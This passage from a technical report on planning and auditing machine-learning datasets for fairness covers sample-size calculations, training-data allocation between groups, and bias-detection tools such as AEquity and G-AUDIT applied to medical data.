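| Disability, pregnancy | Only what people volunteer, published as totals | Protects individuals |
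| Appearance | Skin colour, hair type, clothing and similar features | Allows a finer analysis of errors |

For closed questions, they suggest adding a free-text answer, and not calling it "other".

Perceived attributes are still useful. A vision system works from appearance, so skin tone may explain its errors better than ancestry does, and the Gender Shades audit grouped faces by skin type. People who discriminate also act on what they perceive. And dataset designers usually can't ask the people in web images how they identify. But it is a mistake to record a guess as a fact about someone's identity.

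Fixed categories lose information whoever supplies them, because two people with the label "dark skin" may look quite different. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, tried to do without categories. They showed 1,645 annotators three faces at a time and asked which one looked least like the other two. They then used 638,180 answers about 4,921 faces to train a model that places each face on 22 continuous scales. Several scales matched familiar ideas such as "male", "elderly" or "wide face", although nobody had given the model names for them. Eight of the 22 nearly duplicated another scale.

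Such scales let a team compare degrees of difference, but they still record what annotators perceive. The study found that annotators' own backgrounds affected their answers. A team that must show compliance with discrimination law will also need categories. Where an exact value is available, as with age, it makes sense to record it and group it later, since nobody can recover a birth year from an age band.

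All of this intrudes on people's privacy. Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Europeans can withdraw their consent and ask for their data to be erased, and that Illinois requires consent for the use of facial biometrics, even from public photographs. They suggest recording each person's country of residence so that the team knows which rules apply. However, the UK's data regulator allows organisations to collect sensitive attributes to check for fairness. A team should expect some withdrawals and recruit more people than its minimum, especially in small groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

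Consent and recruitment also cost money. GeoDE, a set of 62,000 crowdsourced photographs of objects with no identifiable people, cost $1.08 per image, or about $67,000. Pressure to fill a quota can also do harm. Some attempts to correct racial bias in data have involved soliciting homeless people of colour.

### Filing the plan in advance

In medicine and psychology, researchers often file their plan publicly before they collect data, a practice called *pre-registration*. In a stricter version, the *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offer this. Andrews and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences do the same for datasets, partly because a team would then know, before spending money on careful collection, that its work will be published.

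A useful plan for a study of bias would specify the purpose, the label and what it stands in for, the groups, the minimum number of items from each group, how gaps between groups will be measured, and how large a gap would count as a problem. It would also include what the team will do if it can't recruit enough people from some group.

Without a filed plan, a team can choose its comparisons after seeing the results. If it compares ten groups with the rest of the population on two measures, it runs 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of one will give a false positive even if no group differs. A team that wants to look fair can dismiss a real gap as the expected false positive, or report only the measure on which its model did well.

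A filed plan can still contain a poor label that no reviewer questions. Andrews and colleagues argue from the experience of journals and don't compare datasets built with and without a filed plan, so the benefit for datasets remains a reasonable guess.

### How many test items each group needs

With 100 test items from a group, an auditor can only estimate the group's error rate to within a wide range. A team that is still planning its dataset can decide how small a gap in error rates between groups it wants to detect, then calculate how many items it needs from each group.

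Suppose the team wants to tell an error rate of 10% in one group from 15% in another. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and asks for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of test items per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

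where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample has to contain about 34,000 items to include 680 from that group.

| Error rates to tell apart | Test items per group | Random sample needed for a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 10,000 |
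| 10% and 15% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 190,000 |

The last column is somewhat too high, because such a sample would measure the larger group's error rate almost exactly. In the middle row, about 400 items from the small group would therefore be enough, or about 20,000 in all. If the team instead chooses its test items by group, it needs only 680 from each, or 1,360 in total. It can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the population.

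Measures that count only some of a group's members, such as equal opportunity and the false negative rate, require larger samples. To compare how often a model fails to predict a death, the team needs 680 deaths per group. In a hospital where 8% of patients die, that means 8,500 patients per group.

Existing records often fall far short of the sample size needed. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. Only three of the hospitals had at least 680 records of Black patients. All 12 together had about 33,600 records, including 306 of Asian patients, which is too few to reliably tell a rate of 10% from one of 15% for Asian patients. Including this calculation in the plan would have revealed the shortage at the start.

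### Dividing the training data between groups

For training data, a team wants to know how far additional items from a group will reduce that group's errors. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a simple model. If $n$ is the total number of training items and $n_g$ the number from group $g$, then

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

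The first term shrinks only as the group's own sample grows, while the second shrinks as the total sample grows, whichever group the added items come from. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the other two terms shrink. If a team trains a separate model for each group, $\tau_g$ is zero and only the group's own sample size matters. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total sample size matters.

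Now fix the total, and write $\gamma_g$ for the group's share of the population. If $p$ is the same for every group, the share of training data that gives the lowest average error across the population is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

This follows from diminishing returns. At the best split, moving an item from one group to another no longer lowers the average.

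For a group that is 2% of the population, with $p = 1$ and the same $\sigma$ in both groups, the best share is $\sqrt{0.02}/(\sqrt{0.02}+\sqrt{0.98})$, or 12.5%. The table shows an example with 10,000 training items and an invented $\sigma^2$ of 10. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own sample.

| | Random sample | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the small group | 200 | 1,250 |
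| Small group's error | 5.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Large group's error | 0.10 points | 0.11 points |
| Average over the population | 0.20 points | 0.13 points |

Oversampling here helps the small group a great deal and barely harms the large group. It also lowers the average error, so a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should want it too. It would stop being worthwhile only if the small group's $\sigma$ were less than a seventh of the large group's, meaning the model needed very few of the small group's own items.

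Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets and found that the value of a group's own data varied widely. With animal and vehicle pictures, nearly all the improvement came from each group's own pictures. Doubling the animal pictures would cut the part of the error that depends on them by about 28%. With book reviews, doubling the history reviews would cut the corresponding part by only 5%, and the total number of reviews mattered more.

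A team doesn't know these values in advance. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a pilot could estimate them, using 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, and repeated the test ten times. The resulting splits gave the worse-off genre the lowest average error of the three strategies they compared. But the estimates were so unstable that, for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot of this size is probably enough to show whether a group's own data matters at all, but not to set an exact quota.

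### When a group's share hardly matters

In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a paper for the Italian AI conference Ital-IA 2025, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested the common belief that models perform worse for underrepresented groups. They took seven datasets and removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In separate runs, they kept everyone but flipped some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

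| Dataset and attribute | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
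| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (US census), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing four-fifths of the group changed little in any of the datasets. In the income data, flipping a fifth of the labels did as much damage as removing every woman. Flipped labels did more damage when other features revealed a person's sex, and the damage shrank as the researchers deleted those features.

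The result seriously challenges planning by headcount, but there are reasons not to generalise it too far. Five of the seven datasets are tables, and their results come from logistic regression, a simple model that doesn't need many examples. A gap can also stay small because results get worse for both groups, as in the census data, where flipped labels lowered the true positive rate for everyone. The experiment also concerns only training data, and Ceccon and colleagues still want plenty of well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing.

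Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation of why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases but not others. They took models that already had some training and trained them further on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

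Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: that the group was scarce in the earlier training data, that the model did badly on it to begin with, or that positive cases were unusually rare or common in it. What did predict the benefit was how far apart the groups lay in the model's *representation*, the list of numbers into which it converts an input before making a decision. Take items with the same correct label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the two groups' representations, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. If two versions of a model share the same representation and differ only in a final layer trained on different mixes of groups, then for any group $a$

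$$\left|\text{accuracy}_1(a) - \text{accuracy}_2(a)\right| \le 2\varepsilon + \left|\text{accuracy}_1 - \text{accuracy}_2\right|$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and equal overall accuracy, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. Distances in real data are often larger, so the bound is loose, but the correlation between distance and benefit held across the datasets.

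A team can use this to decide what to balance. In two large radiology models, groups defined by type of imaging, such as the angle of the X-ray, lay furthest apart. Balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues worry that someone could cite their work as a reason not to collect data from marginalised groups. That would be a mistake, partly because they used coarse groupings such as white and non-white, which can hide a smaller group whose share of the data does matter.

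### When data from a new source does harm

Teams that are short of data often add data from another hospital or website. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital system, then added a second system's images to the training data. They tested the models on images from both systems, divided these into four groups by source and by whether the disease was present, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second source lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations, even though some of the test images came from that source.

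The likely cause is that the models used an image's source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, which appeared in 6.8% of the images from one source and 1.3% of those from another. Even a model shown only an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the centre of an image identified the correct source out of four 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the images that this shortcut would label correctly and fell on the others, as expected if the models were using it.

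Compton and colleagues then removed images without the disease until the disease was equally common in both sources. This improved on the unbalanced mix in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on the original source alone in only 33. Where adding the second source had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. So a team should compare label rates before merging sources, then compare a model trained on the merged data with one trained on the original source alone.

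These groups were defined by source and diagnosis. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) and a later study by Tan and colleagues also looked at race, using intensive-care records to predict deaths. Shen and colleagues found that similarity between hospitals gave some indication of overall performance. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals also cut accuracy for that hospital's worst-off racial group from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the group was too small to measure reliably.

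Tan and colleagues started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the group's share of the added data nor its number of patients reliably predicted the effect. Accuracy tended to improve when the new data brought the model's predicted death rate for a group closer to the true rate. This link is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts too many or too few deaths must be making errors. The link is also hard to use in planning, because a team has to obtain the data and train a model before it can check the predicted rate.

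The small test groups also weaken the negative findings. A sample of 400 patients from one of these hospitals would include only about six Black patients, so a real benefit from better representation could easily go undetected. The experiments are good evidence that adding a hospital's data has unpredictable effects, but weaker evidence that a group's share of the data makes no difference.

### Gaps that more data will not close

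Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts:

$$\text{gap} = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

Each part of the error calls for a different remedy. $N$ is *noise*, the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features. $B$ is *bias*, in the statistical sense unrelated to prejudice, and is the error from a model too rigid to fit the group. $V$ is *variance*, the error that arises because the model depends on which sample it was trained on.

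| Main cause of the gap | How a team can recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The gap narrows as the training set grows | More items, especially from the worse-off group |
| Statistical bias | The gap narrows with a more flexible model | A different model |
| Noise | Neither of these narrows it | New features |

Chen and colleagues applied this to the Adult data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. When they extended the curve to unlimited data, a gap of about 0.04 remained in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. Such extrapolations are uncertain, but a separate estimate also suggested that men's incomes were harder to predict from the recorded features.

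To find out which features might be missing, the researchers looked for the subgroups with the widest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men who earned over $50,000. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. "Manager" may cover a wider range of jobs for women than for men. If so, recording more exact job titles would help, but adding more rows would not. In a different task, predicting book ratings from reviews, the error was larger for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of the less represented gender could close the gap entirely.

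When noise causes unequal error rates, a developer without new features can equalize them only by making the model worse than it needs to be for some people. It is better to ask during planning whether each feature is informative for every group. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a form that asks patients whether they have a "red rash". The question helps to diagnose people with light skin, but the same condition can look different on dark skin. Recruiting more dark-skinned patients to fill in the form would add little, so the team needs a different question.

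This analysis cannot detect faulty labels, because Chen and colleagues measure every error against the recorded outcome and exclude label bias from their scope.

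## Measuring bias while the dataset is still being built

Any plan for a dataset relies partly on guesses about how hard each group will be for a model to learn and which incidental features might mislead the model. Once the first few hundred records arrive, a team can start replacing those guesses with measurements. Two procedures from medical AI, AEquity and G-AUDIT, work on partial data, before anyone trains the intended model. AEquity compares groups to help a team decide whom to recruit and which label to use. G-AUDIT searches the recorded attributes for likely shortcuts.

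### How AEquity scores a group

A model's error usually falls quickly over the first examples and then levels off. It levels off later for a group whose members vary more, because the model needs more examples from that group to learn the pattern. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use a small sample to estimate how many examples each group needs before its error levels off.

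1. The team draws a sample with equal numbers from each group and attaches every label it is considering. In the main tests this meant 512 Black and 512 white patients, about 3% of the available data.
2. It passes each record through the early layers of a model, which turn the record into a list of numbers.
3. For one group and one outcome, it trains an *autoencoder* on those lists. This is a small model that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The team notes the rebuilding error at several sample sizes.
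4. It fits a curve to the errors and uses the curve's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends, to estimate the sample size at which it levels off.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other group, and then for both groups together.

Write $x$ for a record's list of numbers, $\hat{x}_n$ for the autoencoder's reconstruction after training on $n$ records, and $n_g^*$ for the estimated levelling-off point of group $g$. Then

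$$L_g(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x - \hat{x}_n)^2\right], \qquad \text{AEq}_g = \log_2 n_g^*$$

A score of 7 means about 128 records and a score of 8 about 256, so a group that scores one point higher needs twice as many records. Scores are comparable only between groups with the same outcome and the same underlying model.

| Result | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' scores differ much more under one label than under another | The first label may describe different kinds of people in each group | Use the label with the smaller difference |
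| The joint score is below both groups' scores | Records from each group help the model learn the other | Collect equally from both |
| The joint score is above at least one group's score | One group is more varied, and the other's records don't make up for it | Collect more from the group with the higher score |

### AEquity on the health-care labels

Gulamali and colleagues first tried AEquity on the health-care score that used cost as a stand-in for illness. AEquity compares the patients whom each label classifies as high risk, because comparing accuracy between groups would not expose the fault in using cost this way.

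With total cost as the label, the high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). One group therefore needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the groups did not differ significantly. Lower-risk Black and white patients differed under every label, but least under chronic conditions.

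The test recovered an answer that Obermeyer and colleagues had already reached by counting illnesses. AEquity could still save a new team money, because it needs the candidate labels for only about a thousand patients. A team could pay doctors to count those patients' illnesses, compare the labels, and decide whether to pay for the same counts for the remaining patients.

But the method only ranks candidate labels, so somebody has to think of the better one first. It also favours whichever label makes the groups look most alike, which is not always the one closest to what people care about. A disease can actually be more varied in one group, for example because its members reach a doctor later. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference.

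### AEquity on chest X-rays

To decide which patients to add to the chest X-ray training data, Gulamali and colleagues calculated scores for nine diagnostic findings from 1,024 images. They then used the scores to set the proportions in training sets of 30,000 images.

They measured the resulting models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows six of the nine findings for one model type, ResNet-50.

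| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reported reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29.0% |
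| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 | 96.5% |

The percentages are a poor guide to how much patients would gain. The largest is for cardiomegaly, where the gap that was removed was only about 0.01. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients, and for consolidation, the model got worse for everyone. The good results are for atelectasis and oedema, where the model improved by 0.05 and 0.07 for Black patients and got no worse for white patients.

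The gains were smaller when Gulamali and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. For four of the nine findings, the scores pointed to the original mix of patients, so nothing changed. Among the other five, the AUC for Black patients with pneumonia rose from 0.771 to 0.784. The widest gap, for pneumothorax, narrowed from 0.074 to 0.070, but the model got slightly worse for both groups. Balancing the groups, the standard alternative, left that gap at 0.073. These differences are well within the uncertainty, since the interval for Black patients with pneumothorax ran from 0.71 to 0.78.

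The researchers also report results for Black patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The gap in false negative rates between these patients and white patients fell by 33.3%, while the gap in true positive rates fell by 14.4%. The two rates add up to one, so if the gaps were calculated by subtraction, both would shrink by the same percentage. The percentages presumably describe relative gaps, which makes them hard to compare with results from other studies.

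### A case where the rule and the remedy disagree

The third test used data on 47,261 people from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict who would die. Scores from a sample of 400 showed a smaller difference between Black and white participants for death within five years (0.60) than within one year (1.00), so the researchers chose the five-year label.

Gulamali and colleagues then report scores of 7.00 for white participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.00 for both groups combined. Under the published rule, a combined score above the Black participants' score means collecting more data from the group with the higher score, here the white group. They prioritised Black participants instead, and report that bias fell by up to 80%. More data from Black participants may well have helped, but the rule did not lead to that choice.

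The comparison also changed both the prediction window and the sample. The original model predicted death within one year from a sample that matched the survey population, while the new one predicted death within five years from a different mix of people. The improvement that came from the longer window doesn't help someone who needs a one-year forecast.

On this evidence, AEquity is more useful for comparing candidate labels than for setting recruitment quotas. In *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where most of the researchers work, senior author Girish Nadkarni calls such tools "only part of the solution".

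### Looking for shortcuts with G-AUDIT

AEquity does not look for shortcuts, such as the hospital that an X-ray came from. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics, one that mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer and one general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model could learn to associate a certain camera or a ruler with cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a phone. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports an actual case, in which a model had learned to associate doctors' ink markings on the skin with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on marked images.

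In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025; journal version in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues set out a procedure for finding such features in the data. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it carries information about the label, which they call *utility*, and a model can recover it from the data, which they call *detectability*.

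Both measures use *entropy*, written $H$, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. With $Y$ for the label, $A$ for the attribute and $\hat{A}$ for a model's guess at the attribute,

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad \text{detectability} = H(A) - H(A \mid \hat{A})$$

Suppose the two clinics supply 500 images each, and half of the cancer clinic's lesions are malignant but only a tenth of the general clinic's. Overall, 30% are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Once we know the clinic, the entropy is 1 bit for the cancer clinic and 0.47 bits for the general clinic, an average of 0.73. The clinic's utility is the difference, about 0.15 bits. Drenkow and colleagues rescale such figures so that 1 means the attribute determines the label, and correct them for chance agreement.

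The procedure has four steps:

1. List every recorded attribute, including facts about the equipment and the place, and sort continuous ones such as age into bands.
2. Calculate each attribute's utility from the labels and attributes alone. This requires no model.
3. Divide the data into parts. Train a model on all parts but one to guess the attribute from the image or text, use it on the part left out, and repeat until every item has a guess. Calculate detectability from the guesses.
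4. Rank the attributes, and ask a specialist which of the high scorers have a legitimate connection with the label.

The last step matters because a useful medical sign also scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues used intensive-care records to predict death and found that both ventilator use and the absence of a temperature reading were highly detectable. Ventilator use is related to how ill a patient is, but a missing reading may have more to do with the ward's usual practices.

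### Separating the attribute from the disease

A model can sometimes predict an attribute even when the images contain no trace of it. If most of the images from one of two clinics show malignant lesions, a model that recognises malignant lesions will predict the clinic fairly well even if the two clinics' photographs otherwise look exactly alike.

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method for medical images, demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. They left a set of skin images untouched and gave each one a random tag that was more common among malignant lesions. Models trained to predict the tag did much better than chance. The researchers then measured detectability separately among malignant and benign images and combined the results:

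$$\text{conditional detectability} = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y)$$

The result was indistinguishable from zero, as expected when no alteration is visible. With the correction, the method still detected visible alterations, such as image compression, in 32 of 36 tests. The four it missed all used very light compression, which had almost no effect on models trained to recognise malignancy.

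Whether to make this correction depends on what causes what. A disease changes how a lesion looks, so the correction is right for skin images. When a model predicts death from patients' records, the illness in the records helps cause the death, and the same correction can create a false link. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it out for data of this kind. In their example, trauma wounds and disease may be unrelated in the hospital as a whole, but a patient who died without a wound probably had a serious disease, so looking only at patients who died would make the two seem related.

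### The ISIC 2019 skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
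| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient and are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, which the table does not include. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, but the models could still recover the original height. An auditor who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three attributes.

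The ranking of attributes depends on the dataset. In HAM10000, an older collection of skin images that forms part of ISIC 2019, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the images as the greatest concern and skin colour second, ahead of rulers and ink markings. Skin colour ranked last in ISIC 2019, so merging sources can change which attributes a team should worry about.

These scores describe an opportunity for a model to take a shortcut. An experiment in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) gives evidence that models respond to such opportunities. In a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung were on average about three years older than the others. The researchers removed selected patients to widen the difference to 11.2 years, and models trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly.

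### What a utility of 0.05 could do to a model

A model could gain a fair amount from using a mark with a utility of only 0.05 on a scale that ends at 1. In a dataset split evenly between malignant and benign, a mark with two possible values would reach that score if it agreed with the label 63% of the time.

To express this as a loss of performance, Drenkow and colleagues calibrate the scale with an artificial shortcut:

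1. They add an obvious mark to the data, such as a watermark in a fixed place, and make it agree with the label in every item.
2. They flip the mark in a random share of the items, which lowers its utility by a known amount, and train a model to predict the real label.
3. They test the model on images in which the mark follows the same pattern as in training, and again on images in which it always points to the wrong answer.
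4. They record the fall in AUC between the two tests, and repeat the process for other levels of utility.

At utility levels matching those of the top three ISIC attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, would mean that the model ranked three in ten pairs of lesions in the wrong order instead of one in ten.

This is an approximate worst case. No real clinic would have the misleading mark on every benign lesion and on no malignant one, and a real attribute is harder to see than a watermark. Year of collection might lower a deployed model's score by much less than 0.2, or not at all if the model relied on the lesion itself. The calibration gives a reason to investigate an attribute and a rough upper limit on the harm if the shortcut fails.

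### What a score of zero leaves open

Skin colour has a utility of 0.000, which means that malignant lesions are about equally common at every recorded skin colour in ISIC 2019. Skin colour alone therefore can't help a model predict malignancy in this dataset, which rules out one route to bias.

Utility does not measure error rates by skin colour. If a dataset has 1,900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and 20% of the lesions in each group are malignant, utility is zero. But a model trained on it would have 380 examples of malignant lesions on light skin and only 20 on dark skin, so it might learn to find 90% of malignant lesions on light skin and 50% on dark skin. To discover that difference, somebody has to test a trained model on enough images of dark skin.

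A detectability of 0.424 means that models can detect skin colour reasonably well. If the team later added images from a cancer clinic whose patients mostly had dark skin, the utility of skin colour would rise, and the model would already be able to exploit it.

An attribute that seems harmless can also be a proxy for race or sex. Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on 5,201 extracts from medical notes, using three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language, such as writing that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth. In two of the tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups very differently.

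G-AUDIT also assumes that the labels are correct. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* reports that doctors are less likely to order the tests that diagnose severe disease, such as sepsis, for Black patients, so some sick Black patients appear in the data as healthy. Suppose 15% of Black patients and 10% of white patients have a disease, and doctors diagnose 60% of the Black cases and 90% of the white ones. The records would then show the disease in 9% of each group. Race would have a utility of zero because Black patients' lower rate of diagnosis cancels out their higher rate of disease.

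### Attributes that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that are in the records. Researchers quoted in University of Maryland, Baltimore's *AI in medical imaging could magnify inequities* (2023) found that most crowdsourced sets of medical images included no patient demographics. Incomplete records also cause problems. Drenkow and colleagues excluded every ISIC image with a missing attribute, so their scores describe fewer than the full 25,331 images. If one clinic never recorded skin colour, that rule would exclude all its images, and the scores would not reflect whatever distinguished them.

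Researchers can calculate some missing attributes from the images, such as sharpness or contrast, but not others, such as a patient's income or a clinic's referral policy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that detect only one such property. If such a model can separate X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the rest, that property is a possible shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

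Searching more widely also produces more false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) compares 12 shortcut-detection methods on artificial data. Three of them flagged data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but would also have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods flagged.

### Statistical tests for face datasets

A team collecting images of faces may have a simpler question, such as whether the mix of people differs from its target by more than chance would explain. With thousands of images, it will probably use a classifier to guess people's attributes, and then it has to allow for the classifier's mistakes. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes two tests that account for these mistakes.

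The *parity test* compares a group's share of the images with a target. The target is one half for gender, and the group's estimated share of the world's population for age and skin type. In effect, it tests whether a measured representation bias could be due to sampling chance. The *equal representation test* checks whether age or skin type is distributed differently among the men and the women in the images.

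For the parity test, they first check the classifier against a set of hand-labelled images to find its accuracy $a$. They then replace a random share $1-a$ of its guesses with random draws from the target, run the test, and repeat this many times. If the classifier puts a group's share at $\hat{s}$ and the target is $\pi$, the share after replacement is on average

$$a\hat{s} + (1-a)\pi$$

This always moves the result towards the target. Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy labels 60% of the faces as men, against a target of 50%. The replacement lowers that share to 59%. But if the classifier mistakes men for women at the same rate as women for men, 62.5% of the faces are really men. The classifier's errors had already made the gap look smaller than it is, and the correction shrinks it further.

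The tests showed the same leniency when Lafargue and colleagues tried them on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The correction raised the number of parity tests that found no bias from 6 to 20 out of 135. It also changed 88 of 126 results in the equal representation test, 84 of them towards finding no bias. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and say they would rather encourage people to use the method than catch every problem. That choice is defensible for a first screening, but it makes the method a poor basis for certifying compliance.

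The method finds large differences. In CelebA, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men. The company that supplied the generated faces had aimed for nearly equal numbers in four ethnic categories. Among these faces, however, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest.

Unlike G-AUDIT, which checks whether an attribute predicts the label, these tests don't use labels. A team can therefore run them on the first batch of faces, before anyone has annotated the faces for the task, but the results don't show whether a difference will affect a model. Significance also depends on sample size. In a set of 200,000 faces, a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, though it would hardly matter in practice. A team should therefore decide how large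 a difference it will tolerate and consider the size of the gap as well as the test result.

### Running the checks during collection

The researchers demonstrated all these tools on existing datasets. Gulamali and colleagues simulated collecting more X-rays of Black patients by drawing them from an existing archive. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) chose their checks and remedies in advance, as a team would before collecting data, but they also used existing public data. Real collection differs in several ways that could make these tools work better or worse.

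Records don't arrive in random order. If a project spends its first six months at one clinic, every record comes from that clinic, so the clinic attribute has zero utility by definition. The shortcut appears only when a second clinic starts to send images. A team could check for it earlier by first collecting a small batch from every planned source and running G-AUDIT on those records.

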